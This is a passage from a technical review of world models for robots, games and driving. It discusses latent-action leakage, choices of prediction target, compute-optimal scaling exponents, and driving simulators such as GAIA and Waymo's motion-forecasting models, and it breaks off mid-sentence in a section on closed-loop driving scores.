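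They then tested LAPA, an earlier latent-action model, on robot recordings paired with edited copies in which a different robot made the same movement. They computed a code from an early frame of the original and a later frame of the copy, then used the decoder to apply it to the original. The decoder produced something close to the substitute robot, and PSNR against the original's next frame fell by 7.3 decibels. A code for the movement alone would have kept the original robot in the picture.

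Garrido and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they spliced the start of one video to the end of another. Prediction error at the cut at least doubled with every type of code, so none of the codes could carry a complete new scene. The two findings are compatible, because a code may be too small to describe an unfamiliar room but still hold the colour and shape of a robot. The prediction targets also differ, since LAPA reconstructs pixels while the models Garrido and colleagues trained predict the features of a frozen encoder. The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies less leakage with features if the encoder responds weakly to irrelevant changes.

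Leakage harms control because a robot's command doesn't contain the extra information that the code carried in training. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, found signs of the problem in DreamDojo. When they gave its encoder the same frame twice, the code should have been close to zero, but it was about half as large as a typical latent action. Even after training on robot data, DreamDojo's rollouts kept moving when the command was zero. These findings come from a group promoting its own remedy, which gives the robot and the objects it handles more weight in the reconstruction, groups similar actions together and penalises large codes for identical frames. The remedy reduced errors in following robot actions by 35% in the smaller DreamDojo and 30% in the larger one. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos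 for World Action Models* (2026) describes a simpler precaution, which is to add noise to the future frame before it reaches the action network so that the network cannot copy it.

A model can also fail by ignoring a good action signal. Gao and colleagues point out that most robot recordings show experts at work. If every operator who approaches a cup grasps it, the earlier frames are enough to predict the grasp, and the model can reach a low loss without using the command. It will then predict a grasp even when a planner gives it commands that stop the gripper short of the cup.

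The usual way to check whether a model uses its actions is to swap in actions from another recording and measure how much its prediction error grows. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) counts actions as ignored if the error grows by less than 10%. The check can mislead in both directions. In a simulation that *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) examines, 42% of one-step swaps left the rendered image exactly the same, so even a perfect model's error would not have grown. A model may also respond to every change of action but predict the wrong result. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) therefore compares several actions from the same starting state and checks whether each predicted change is closer to the simulator's result for that action than to its results for the others.

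### Three targets and their losses

With discrete tokens, the model assigns a probability to every code in the tokeniser's vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss for a sequence of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(cᵢ | earlier tokens, actions)

where cᵢ is the correct code at position i. If a token has two equally likely values, the lowest possible average loss on it is log 2, or about 0.69. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 codes scores 6.9. The loss takes no account of appearance, so the model gets no credit for favouring a code that looks almost identical to the correct one. A different tokeniser changes the loss scale, and it can also change the best division of compute, as Pearce and colleagues found.

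DreamDojo and CLAP predict continuous latents, the arrays of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses video. Flow matching, which DreamDojo uses, mixes the true latents x with random noise ε and trains the network to find the direction from one to the other:

xₛ = (1 − s)x + sε

L = E‖u(xₛ, s, c) − (ε − x)‖²

The noise level s runs from 0 to 1, c stands for the earlier frames and the actions, and u is the network's output. The full DreamDojo generates video by starting from pure noise and removing it in 35 steps. Diffusion models such as CLAP use a related loss.

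This loss is hard to interpret because it would be well above zero even for a perfect world model, and its size would depend on how often training used each noise level. At s = 1, the input contains no information about the future, so the smallest possible error is the variance of x given the past and the actions. Near s = 0, the input almost reveals x, and what remains to be predicted is mostly random noise that no network could infer. DreamDojo's total loss also includes a term for changes between frames.

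The third target is the output of a frozen image or video encoder. Garrido and colleagues use V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta, and minimise

L = ‖sₜ₊₁ − p(s₀, …, sₜ, zₜ)‖₁

where sₜ now stands for the features of frame t, zₜ for the latent action and p for the predictor. RoboJEPA's loss is of the same kind. It measures distance in feature space, so its size depends on the scale of the features and on what the encoder keeps. Freezing the encoder matters. If it trains together with the predictor, the pair can lower the loss by dropping whatever is hard to predict. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of features that keep a robot arm's colour and rough outline but lose its fast-changing pose.

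Losses on different targets have different lowest possible values and penalise different mistakes, so converting them to a common scale doesn't make them comparable. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, trained the same world model on several sets of latents and divided each prediction error by the variance of the latents. Changing the latents cut this error by 80%, from 0.232 to 0.046. The pixel error of the decoded videos barely changed, from 0.01434 to 0.01428, so most of the apparent progress came from the latents being easier to predict.

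### Should a world model predict pixels?

Yann LeCun, a co-author of Garrido and colleagues' study, has long argued that predicting every pixel wastes a model's capacity. Controlling a robot doesn't require predicting how each leaf outside the window moves, and many such details are unpredictable anyway. The contact between a gripper and a cup matters for control, but it may cover only 20 by 20 pixels of a 640 by 480 image, or 0.13% of the pixels in a loss that weights them all equally. LeCun proposes instead predicting features that omit details like the motion of the leaves.

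Defenders of generative models reply that regression handles uncertainty badly. Suppose a push near the rim tips the cup over half the time and slides it otherwise. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which may not correspond to any possible state of the cup. An absolute-error loss produces the median of each feature, which can also mix values from different futures. A model of tokens can assign half the probability to each outcome, and a diffusion or flow-matching model can generate a tipped cup in one sample and an upright one in another. A planner given both outcomes can avoid pushes that risk tipping the cup.

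But regression can represent several futures too if the model receives an extra variable that selects one of them. Garrido and colleagues present the latent action z as such a variable, so that the past and z together leave only one future to predict. The problem returns when the robot has to act, because its command determines the push but not how the cup reacts. Unless something else supplies the rest of z, the model again predicts an average of the possible futures.

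Deciding which details are irrelevant is also risky. Scardecchia and Yang collect cases in which researchers trained decoders on features learned without reconstruction and found information missing. Some features had lost only background texture, which LeCun would want discarded, but in long rollouts others had lost the gripper's orientation, which a robot needs. Predicted images are also useful because a vision-language model can judge from them whether a simulated attempt succeeded.

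### Making latents easier to predict

Scardecchia and Yang, at New York University, looked for a compromise. Most video world models predict latents from an autoencoder trained only to reproduce images, and nothing in that training makes the next latent easy to predict. The pair took the autoencoder of the image generator FLUX.1 and trained it further on the Bridge robot videos with a combined loss:

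L = (1 − λ) · reconstruction + λ · temporal term

One version of the temporal term rewards latents from which a small network can predict the next latent, given the action. Another rewards pairs of latents from which the action between them can be inferred, as in an inverse dynamics model. Predictable latents tend to lose detail, so the researchers also gave the decoder an earlier frame, from which it can copy whatever has not changed. They then froze each autoencoder and trained identical diffusion world models on its latents.

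To test how useful the models are for control, Scardecchia and Yang ran three robot policies inside each one on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, judged success from three frames of each attempt. They then correlated the simulated success rates with published rates from real robots, once with ten denoising steps per prediction and once with two, which takes much less compute.

| Autoencoder training | Latent error | Pixel error (× 10⁻³) | FVD | Correlation with real success, 10 steps | Correlation, 2 steps |
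|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.232 | 14.34 | 39.1 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, decoder sees an earlier frame | 0.212 | 14.00 | 36.0 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Same decoder, plus inverse dynamics | 0.155 | 13.07 | 33.2 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Same decoder, plus latent prediction | 0.046 | 14.28 | 45.6 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With two steps, the improvement is large. The models trained on reconstruction alone ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots, while both models with a temporal term ranked them correctly. With ten steps, the gain from 0.51 to 0.62 could be chance (p = 0.076), and the original FLUX.1 autoencoder reached 0.57 without further training. Each correlation comes from a single training run. In a check on 48 real recordings, the judge made six mistakes, all of them failures that it counted as successes. Doubling the world models' training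 did not change the pattern. With two steps, the correlation was then 0.20 for reconstruction with the new decoder and 0.68 for the best model with a temporal term.

The latents that agreed best with real robots had the worst FVD in the table and higher pixel error than the inverse-dynamics version, so choosing by the usual measures of video quality would have led to a different choice. In long rollouts, though, their pixel error was 18% lower than with reconstruction alone.

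## Dividing compute between model size and data

After choosing its footage, action signal and prediction target, a team has to decide how large a network to train. Pearce and colleagues (ICML 2025) measured which split of compute between parameters and data gives a world model of gameplay the lowest loss. They also measured the best split for behaviour cloning on the same recordings, and it was very different.

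### The training runs

The *Bleeding Edge* recordings contain 530,713 individual playing sessions of about nine minutes each. Pearce and colleagues give the total as 8.6 years, but the 1.63 billion frames they list amount to just over five years at ten frames per second. They also used a smaller dataset of 355 million frames, about 1.1 years of play, from one map, Sky Garden.

The group first trained two tokenisers and froze them, so that a given frame always produced the same tokens. The smaller one turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into 256 tokens. That was the fewest tokens that kept most of the important gameplay, but it lost details such as an opponent's health bar. The larger one turns an image of 180 by 300 pixels into 540 tokens and reproduces the picture better. Each token is one of 4,096 codes. The controller input adds 16 tokens, with each joystick axis rounded to one of eleven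 values, so each time step takes 272 or 556 tokens.

Transformers then learned to predict the image tokens from the tokens before them. Each received ten time steps at once, or one second of play. The group trained five sizes with the smaller tokeniser, from 15 to 206 million parameters, and six with the larger, from 4 to 206 million. It searched for the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) at the smallest size, then started from that rate for the next size up.

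Each model had a constant learning rate throughout training. Many developers lower the rate towards the end, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run has a higher loss than a shorter run planned to end at that point. With a constant rate, every checkpoint can count as a finished run of that length, so each model size needs only one run.

The fits use training loss, so they depend on the model rarely training on the same footage twice. Pearce and colleagues describe their runs as free of repeats, but their appendix allows up to four passes over the data.

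### Two ways to find the best size

For each budget C, the group looked for the N and D that give the lowest loss, and assumed that both follow power laws:

N_opt(C) = a₀C^a and D_opt(C) = b₀C^b

The frontier fit takes these quantities directly from the models on the compute-optimal frontier. The group plotted model size against compute budget on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, whose slope is a. The same procedure with tokens gives b. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the training curves, but it works only if the curves cross, so each small model has to train long enough for a larger one to overtake it.

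Where the curves did not cross, the group estimated the five constants in the two-part formula for L(N, D) with a parametric fit to every point on every curve. They then calculated a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). This method needs less compute, but it depends on every curve following the assumed formula, and any error in α or β shifts the recommended division of compute.

| Model | Frontier fit: N, D | Parametric fit: N, D |
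|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per frame | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| World model, 540 tokens per frame | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.78, 0.22 |
| Behaviour cloning, 540 tokens per frame | Curves did not cross | 0.32, 0.68 |
| Behaviour cloning, one embedding per frame | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.47, 0.53 |

With 256 tokens per frame, model size and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases, which is also what Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. Model size should grow considerably faster than data when each frame has 540 tokens.

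### The effect of the tokeniser

The 256-token world model learned from one map at low resolution and used a convolutional tokeniser, while the 540-token model learned from seven maps at higher resolution and used a transformer tokeniser. Any of these differences, as well as the difference in token count, could have contributed to the rise from 0.49 to 0.62.

In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues used RT-1, a dataset of 14 days of robot-arm recordings, to train five tokenisers that differed only in the number of tokens per image: 16, 36, 64, 100 or 256. For each tokeniser they trained world models of five sizes, repeated everything three times and applied the frontier fit. The exponent for model size rose with the number of tokens. This is useful evidence because the footage and resolution stayed the same, but the networks were tiny, with 80,000 to 990,000 parameters.

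The group found the same pattern in text. The exponent for model size was 0.66 for language models trained on a collection of books with each character as a separate token. It fell to 0.44 on the same books with GPT-2's tokeniser, which packs several characters into each token.

Results on images give further support. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, with 35 runs at each of three resolutions, and projected the best model size for budgets of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations. When the goal is to learn features for image classification, the projections imply that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.46 at 16 by 16 pixels, 0.53 at 32 by 32 and 0.66 at 64 by 64. When the goal is to complete the lower half of an image, the exponent also rises with resolution, from 0.45 to 0.48 to 0.58.

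Nobody has fully explained why the exponent depends on the number of tokens per frame. Pearce and colleagues reason that splitting a frame into more tokens makes each token easier to predict, because neighbouring tokens carry more information about it. Easier predictions should need both a smaller network and fewer examples. But the argument doesn't establish whether network size or the number of examples should shrink faster, which determines the exponent.

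A team that changes its tokeniser should repeat the fit. The exponents and losses can't help it choose a tokeniser. A team that needs its model to track health bars may need 540 tokens per image, regardless of the scaling law for 256.

### Why behaviour cloning needs a different split

The first cloning model in the table used the same transformer design, tokeniser and recordings as the 540-token world model and differed only in what it had to predict. But its best division of compute favours data, with exponents of 0.32 for model size and 0.68 for tokens. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons for this.

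The first is that the cloning model's training signal is sparse. Of the 556 tokens in a time step, the world model learns from the 540 that describe the image (97%), while the cloning model learns only from the 16 that describe the action (about 3%). The cloning model still uses compute to process the image tokens but gets no direct training signal from them.

Action labels are also coarser targets than image tokens. An image token represents a particular colour and texture in one patch of the screen, and some tokens may occur only on one map or during one character's special ability. Pushing the stick forward gets the same label whether the player is chasing an enemy, escaping from one or heading for a checkpoint.

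To test this explanation, the researchers trained small transformers on Shakespeare's text to predict each next character from up to 16 preceding characters. With ordinary training, the exponent for model size was 0.63. It fell to 0.15 when they computed the loss only on the last character and grouped the 128 possible characters at random into two classes for the model to predict.

Pearce and colleagues compare this with a fall from 0.66 to 0.32 in the game experiments, but the 0.66 is for the other cloning architecture and comes from the frontier fit. Using the parametric fit for every exponent gives a better comparison. By that method, moving from world modelling to cloning lowered the exponent from 0.78 to 0.32, a drop of 0.46, and the changes to the Shakespeare task lowered it by 0.48. These drops are nearly equal, so the explanation looks better supported than the original comparison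 suggests.

In the second cloning architecture, a small convolutional network turns each frame into an embedding, a single list of numbers, which it passes to the transformer. The transformer then runs once per action instead of processing 556 tokens. With a million parameters, predicting an action takes about two million operations, compared with about a billion for the tokenised version. The tokenised model can do far more elaborate computation with the same parameters, so it keeps improving for much longer before a larger network overtakes it. The model with embeddings levels off early, and its frontier fit favours parameters over data, with exponents of 0.66 for parameters and 0.34 for data.

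That reversal is less certain than it looks, because it comes from comparing exponents estimated with two kinds of fit. When the parametric fit is used for both models, the exponent still rises, from 0.32 for the tokenised model to 0.47 for the model with embeddings. But at 0.47, the best division still slightly favours data.

### A worked budget

Suppose a team has 10¹⁹ operations to spend and uses the 540-token tokeniser. Pearce and colleagues found that the best world model at this budget has 110 million parameters. From C = 6ND,

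D = 10¹⁹ / (6 × 1.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens

At 556 tokens per time step, that is 27 million frames, or about 757 hours of play at ten frames per second. The best cloning model at the same budget has only 11 million parameters but processes ten times as many tokens, equivalent to about 7,570 hours of play.

The next table shows how the team should divide ten times the compute between model size and data. It takes the model sizes that Pearce and colleagues report and scales them up using the exponents. The token count is the number that uses the rest of the budget.

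| Model and fit | Exponent for N | Parameters at 10¹⁹ | Play at 10¹⁹ | Parameters at 10²⁰ | Play at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, frontier | 0.62 | 110 million | 757 hours | 459 million | 1,816 hours |
| World model, parametric | 0.78 | 110 million | 757 hours | 663 million | 1,256 hours |
| Behaviour cloning, parametric | 0.32 | 11 million | 7,570 hours | 23 million | 36,200 hours |

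With ten times the compute, the world-model team needs between 1.7 and 2.4 times the footage. The cloning team needs almost five times the footage, or about 1.3 billion frames, which is nearly all of the training portion of the *Bleeding Edge* dataset. A group with a few thousand hours of recordings therefore has enough data for another tenfold increase in compute for world modelling, but not for this kind of cloning. The even split found with 256 tokens falls between these cases and needs about three times the parameters and three times the data. According to the frontier fit, cloning with one embedding per frame would need 4.6 times the parameters and 2.2 times the frames.

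The starting points are rough because Pearce and colleagues chose each best size from the models they had trained, and the neighbours of the 110-million-parameter model have 52 and 206 million. For cloning, the reported sizes also contradict the fitted exponent. The best size grows 5.5 times, from 2 million parameters at 10¹⁸ operations to 11 million at 10¹⁹, but an exponent of 0.32 predicts growth of 2.1 times. That exponent rests on only four sizes and on curves that had not levelled off, so it is too uncertain for planning, though it suggests that cloning needs much more data.

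Copying the language-model ratio of data to parameters can still be wrong when the exponent is near one half, because the exponent describes how size and data should grow but doesn't determine their starting ratio. Yan and colleagues give about 20 tokens per parameter as the usual ratio for language models, and found that networks predicting raw pixels needed more than 400. The world model in the example uses 138. With a compute budget of 10¹⁹, a team that used a ratio of 20 for this model would train a network of 289 million parameters, more than two and a half times the optimal size.

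### Does the law extrapolate?

Pearce and colleagues tested their 256-token law on a model of 894 million parameters, trained with about ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the law. The model's loss came closest to the predicted loss at around 1.58 × 10²¹ operations. At that point, the model's size and the number of tokens it had processed both matched the predicted optimum for that compute budget well. The loss remained slightly above the prediction, which the researchers attribute to limited tuning of the learning rate and batch size (the amount of data used in each training step).

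This is good evidence that the loss curve continues smoothly, but weaker evidence about how best to divide compute. A single run can't show that a model of 500 million or 1.5 billion parameters would have done worse with the same compute. The model had also processed nearly 1.1 billion frames from a set of 355 million by then, so it had seen each one at least three times. That is within the group's limit of four passes, but the run was no longer a test with fresh data. The group didn't run a similar test for the 540-token law, whose exponent is less certain.

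The doubt arises because the two fits disagree in some cases. For 256 tokens they give similar values, 0.49 and 0.52. For 540 tokens they give 0.62 and 0.78, and for cloning with embeddings 0.66 and 0.47. The parametric estimate is the higher one for 540 tokens and the lower one for cloning, so no simple correction will reconcile the two fits.

The formula is one likely source of error. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws to the lower-compute runs in Farseer, a collection of language-model training runs, and tested them on the highest-compute runs. The two-part formula that Pearce and colleagues used was the least accurate for models close to the best ratio of data to parameters, which are the models that matter for dividing a compute budget. Its average error on them was 3.47%. A constant exponent is also an assumption, and Zholus and colleagues described the loss of their robot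 world models with a law whose exponent changes with compute.

The frontier fit does not use the formula, but it relies on few points. The five model sizes in the 256-token fit span a factor of 14, and the six in the 540-token fit span a factor of about 50. Pearce and colleagues give no error ranges for the exponents.

An older result also conflicts with that of Pearce and colleagues. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on text, images, video and mathematics, and found that the best model size grew as about C^0.7 in every case, which would leave only C^0.3 for data (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020). Pearce and colleagues cite this as a finding that the tokeniser makes no difference, and attribute their own result to better methods.

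The detailed results vary more than the headline figure suggests. Henighan and colleagues encoded the same 64 by 64 images in two ways, and got an exponent of 0.64 with 256 tokens and 0.70 with 1,024. Pearce and colleagues later reported a difference in the same direction, although Henighan's two tokenisers also had different numbers of codes. With raw pixels, the exponent showed no steady trend as the resolution rose, going from 0.64 to 0.75 and then to 0.65. The exponent for video was 0.71, but it came from only about 100 hours of footage in half-second clips.

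Yan and colleagues trace the high values to a flaw in how Henighan and colleagues estimated the losses of shorter runs, which was to use losses from partway through long runs. The learning rate had not yet come down at those points, so short training looked worse than it was and larger networks looked more attractive. Pearce and colleagues also use checkpoints from partway through training, but they keep the learning rate constant, which removes most of this problem.

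### Later fits for video and images

More recent studies use a third method, the IsoFLOP profile. A team picks a compute budget, trains networks of many sizes on that budget, fits a parabola to their losses, and takes the size at its lowest point as the best. Repeating this for several budgets gives the exponent.

In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied this method to text-to-video models, with five compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. They first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size depend on model size and the amount of data. With those settings, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.41, so more of each increase in compute should go to data than to model size. The parametric fit gave an exponent of 0.43. Their formula predicted to within 0.15% the loss of a 720-million-parameter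 model trained with nearly 100 times the largest budget in the profiles.

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same learning rate and batch size for every model. The profiles gave an exponent of 0.52 and the parametric fit gave 0.36. Poor tuning had raised the measured exponent and made the two methods disagree. It may have had a similar effect in the *Bleeding Edge* study. Pearce and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each model size, but they kept the batch size at about half a million tokens for all the world models in their fits. Yin and colleagues found that the best batch size grows with model size and, more steeply, with the amount of data.

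*Chimera* (2026), which also adapted its settings to each model size, reaches a different answer for text-to-video models. Its developers trained 30 models from scratch on low-resolution video, without repeating any clip, and fitted the results in three ways. The exponents for model size were 0.564 from the frontier, 0.555 from IsoFLOP profiles and 0.544 from the parametric fit. The same architecture trained on still images gave 0.505, 0.481 and 0.516. The developers suggest that video favours larger networks because the network has to model the motion of objects and the camera as well as the appearance of the scene. The three video estimates come from the same runs, so they do not independently confirm one another. When the developers refitted the video formula to random subsets of the models, the middle 80% of the exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.80.

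For transformers that generate images token by token, *Know, then Draw* (2026) reports exponents of 0.47 for model size and 0.53 for data, based on 18 models. These are close to the exponents for the 256-token world model, which works in a similar way. Yan and colleagues found a size exponent of 0.55 for predicting raw pixels at 32 by 32. They also found that the best division depends on the task. The best size exponent for completing pictures was 0.49, so a team that minimised pixel loss would have trained too large a network on too little data for that task.

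Driving is the closest of these subjects to control. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* that larger compute budgets favour larger video models. They give no exponent for the division, but their separate fits for model size and data imply one. Loss above its floor fell with model size at an exponent of 0.21 and with the number of clips processed at an exponent of about 0.74. In the parametric formula, these give a = 0.74 / (0.21 + 0.74), or about 0.78. A steep benefit from data favours larger networks because a modest amount of extra training removes most of the error that comes from too little data, and the remaining error depends mainly on model size.

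None of these later models received actions in the training runs used to fit their formulas, so the formulas are only indirect evidence about world models. The next table compares them at compute budgets of 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations.

| Study | Prediction target | Exponent for N | Best size at 10¹⁹ | Best size at 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Video latents | 0.41 | 119 million | 2.1 billion |
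| *Chimera*, parametric fit | Video latents | 0.54 | 119 million | 5.1 billion |
| Pearce and colleagues, 540 tokens | Gameplay tokens | 0.62 | 110 million | 8.0 billion |
| Henighan and colleagues | Video tokens | 0.71 | 66 million | 8.9 billion |

At 10¹⁹ operations, three of the four recommended model sizes nearly coincide. Some of this agreement is luck, since the studies count compute and parameters differently, and *Chimera* counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. The studies disagree mostly about how fast model size should grow with compute. At 10²² operations, far beyond the runs of the first three studies, the recommended sizes differ by a factor of four. Extrapolating from Pearce and colleagues' starting point with the parametric exponent of 0.78 would give 24 billion parameters.

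### What the wrong size costs

The video formula fitted for *Chimera* gives an idea of how much these disagreements matter:

L = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

With 10²⁰ operations of training compute, the best network has about 417 million parameters and reaches a loss of 0.1452. A network twice that size, trained on half the data, reaches 0.1459. A correctly sized network would reach that same loss with 16% less compute. A network half the best size wastes about as much compute, and one three times the best size wastes about a third.

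If gameplay models have a similarly flat optimum, the difference between exponents of 0.62 and 0.78 hardly matters for the next tenfold increase in compute. The optimal model size would be 459 million parameters with the first and 663 million with the second, and choosing the wrong one would waste roughly 5% of the compute. After a thousandfold increase, the two sizes would differ by a factor of three, and the wrong choice would waste about a third of the compute. A team can therefore rely on a small-scale fit for its next model, but should run new IsoFLOP profiles before planning one that uses hundreds of times more compute.

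The flat optimum also lets a team choose a smaller model. Yin and colleagues point out that a network somewhat below the best size loses little in quality and takes less compute to run. At 10²² operations, their tuned formula gives a recommended size of 2.4 billion parameters, compared with 4.0 billion from the untuned profiles, with a similar predicted loss. Running compute matters more for a world model used in planning by search, so training a network of half the best size for longer can then be worth the extra sixth in training compute.

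## Scaling prediction in driving

Cars record their speed and steering alongside camera images, so driving companies can collect footage and exact actions together. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, used such recordings to make an early scaling forecast. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes a world model trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London.

A tokeniser turns each frame into 576 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 possible codes. At every time step the model also receives 32 text tokens and two action values, which are the car's speed and the curvature of its path. It processes 26 frames, or about four seconds of driving, and learns to predict the image tokens one after another. The model has 6.5 billion parameters, and a separate diffusion network with 2.6 billion parameters turns the predicted tokens into smooth video.

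To forecast the predictor's final loss, the group trained smaller versions with 650,000 to 650 million parameters, each using less than a twentieth of the full-size model's compute. They measured cross-entropy on image tokens from held-out driving video and fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant for the irreducible loss. The curve accurately predicted the full-size model's loss.

That forecast covers only total compute, and Hu and colleagues did not test how to divide a budget between parameters and footage. By a rough count from the published settings, the final run used 7.9 × 10²¹ operations. Applying the frontier exponent for gameplay with 540 tokens per frame gives an optimal size of about 6.9 billion parameters at that budget, so the size they chose looks reasonable. The run processed about three times as many frames as the footage contains at the model's frame rate.

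The evidence that GAIA-1 responds correctly to actions is a set of selected videos. In one, the researchers steer the car right, towards oncoming traffic, and the approaching vehicle swerves to avoid it. No driving policy used the model, so the loss forecast was not a forecast of better driving.

### Larger models and less scaling evidence

Wayve's next model, *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), replaced discrete tokens with continuous latents and flow matching. It has 8.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 25 million two-second clips (roughly 13,900 hours) from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, each filmed by five or six cameras at once. Its tokeniser encodes each camera frame in about 53 latent positions, an eleventh of GAIA-1's count. Users can set the positions of other vehicles, the weather and the road layout.

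Russell and colleagues publish no comparison of model sizes, and GAIA-1's curve can't be applied to their model because their flow-matching loss is a different quantity from GAIA-1's cross-entropy. They report that validation loss tracked human preferences over the course of training better than the usual video-quality measures did. But they measured this on videos generated from scratch, without past frames, so the result supports using loss to judge how good the video looks but doesn't show whether the model predicts what a steering command will do.

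GAIA-3 followed in December 2025 with 15 billion parameters and a tokeniser twice as large (James, 2025). According to EVMagz, Wayve used about ten times more data than for GAIA-2. Wayve designed GAIA-3 mainly for testing driving systems. Because model size, data and tokeniser changed together, the launch reports can't show how much each contributed.

Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, built its Waymo World Model by adapting Genie 3, a general video model, to driving. It trained the model further to produce both camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements from a car's laser scanner. The resulting model responds to driving inputs, scene layouts and written instructions. Engineers can use it to investigate whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it yielded.

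Waymo argues for starting with general video because its cars will almost never film a tornado or an elephant on the road, while a large and varied video collection may contain both. This is a sensible reason to expect wider coverage, but Waymo's announcement supports it with demonstrations and gives no parameter count, amount of data or scaling curve. Even if a simulated tornado looks realistic, the simulated car may not handle correctly in the wind.

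The French laboratory valeo.ai has published more of its numbers. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) trained VaViM, a video predictor that receives no actions, on more than 1,700 hours of online driving footage. Their scaling formula predicted the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model to within 0.06%. However, they fitted the formula's five constants to only six checkpoints, saved from two smaller models after 25%, 50% and 75% of the data.

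Bartoccioni and colleagues report that the best number of clips grows as N^0.962, where N is the number of model parameters. This implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.51, although their published constants imply 0.46 by the standard derivation. Both values are close to 0.5, at which model size and data grow equally with compute, and far from the 0.78 implied by the separate fits in Besnier and colleagues' driving study. A team planning a driving video model therefore has no settled exponent to use.

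### Waymo's study of road users' paths

In the largest scaling study in driving, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo to predict where road users will go. The inputs are a map, the state of the traffic lights and the recent positions and speeds of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which Waymo's perception software has already extracted from the sensors. The models receive no video. From five seconds of history, each model predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users, usually including Waymo's own car.

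The models output motion tokens, each representing a small displacement seen from above. At every step, they predict each road user's movement from the earlier movements of all eight, so a simulated cyclist can react to a car that has pulled out. The group calls this a simple form of world modelling.

The data came from 59.8 million 30-second segments of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, or about 500,000 hours, though the dataset statistics also give a figure of 447,000 hours. The group cut these segments into 541 million training examples that start 1.5 seconds apart. Each example lasts 16 seconds, so neighbouring ones share over 90% of their content, and the number of examples greatly overstates the amount of distinct driving.

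The models had 0.9 to 118 million parameters, and Baniodeh and colleagues compared them at seven compute budgets using IsoFLOP profiles. The lowest cross-entropy at each budget followed a power law, with a constant added to capture a slight levelling off. The best sizes grew as

N ∝ C^(0.63 ± 0.08) and D ∝ C^(0.44 ± 0.06)

where D counts training examples. Ten times the compute should therefore go to a model about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The size exponent is about one and a half times the data exponent. Even so, the best model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model at the same budget. The group suspects that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of data to meet the less common manoeuvres.

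The exponent of 0.63 almost equals the 0.62 for gameplay video, but the two studies measured different losses. Much of a video model's loss comes from predicting appearance, while Waymo's models can lower their loss only by predicting movement better. For Waymo's own car, the predicted movement is also a driving plan, so that part of the loss is an action error, as in behaviour cloning. Evidence that this loss predicts good driving therefore doesn't automatically apply to a loss on pixels or image tokens.

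The study is also relevant to teams that lack recorded actions. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models to predict only the paths of other road users, and the models still learned to predict the path of the car collecting the data. For training, ten miles of other road users' driving were worth about as much as two to three miles of the car's own. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere could be less useful.

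### Open-loop and closed-loop driving scores

The usual open-loop score in driving is average displacement error (ADE). A policy proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the evaluator averages its distance from the path that the human driver took:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖

where yₜ is the proposed position at step t and ŷₜ the recorded one. This penalises a car for merging now if the human driver merged two seconds later, although both may be safe. Researchers therefore often let the model propose several paths and count only the closest, a score called minADE. That is fairer to a forecaster, but a car has to choose one path before it knows which was closest.

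A model may need very little information about the road to get a good open-loop score. Bartoccioni and colleagues cite AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the car's own motion and can match far more complex systems that use cameras. On a clear road, a model can usually match the human driver by predicting that the car will continue as before.

Closed-loop scores come from driving in a simulator. Baniodeh and colleagues first briefly fine-tuned each model to follow a planned route. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths. The system chose one close to the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress, and carried out only its first tenth of a second. Some simulated road users followed their recorded movements, while others reacted to the car.

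A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The number of failures fell smoothly as training compute grew, as did the loss and minADE. This is encouraging because the models differed mainly in scale, whereas earlier studies that found no such link compared systems with different designs. But two of the three failure criteria are based on how closely the car matches a human's progress, which the models were trained to imitate. The group also warns that its compute range is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

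Bartoccioni and colleagues found a different pattern when they added a module that outputs driving paths to VaViM. They tested the resulting policy, VaVAM, in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera views as the car moves and places another vehicle on a collision course. Each scenario earns

5 if there is no collision
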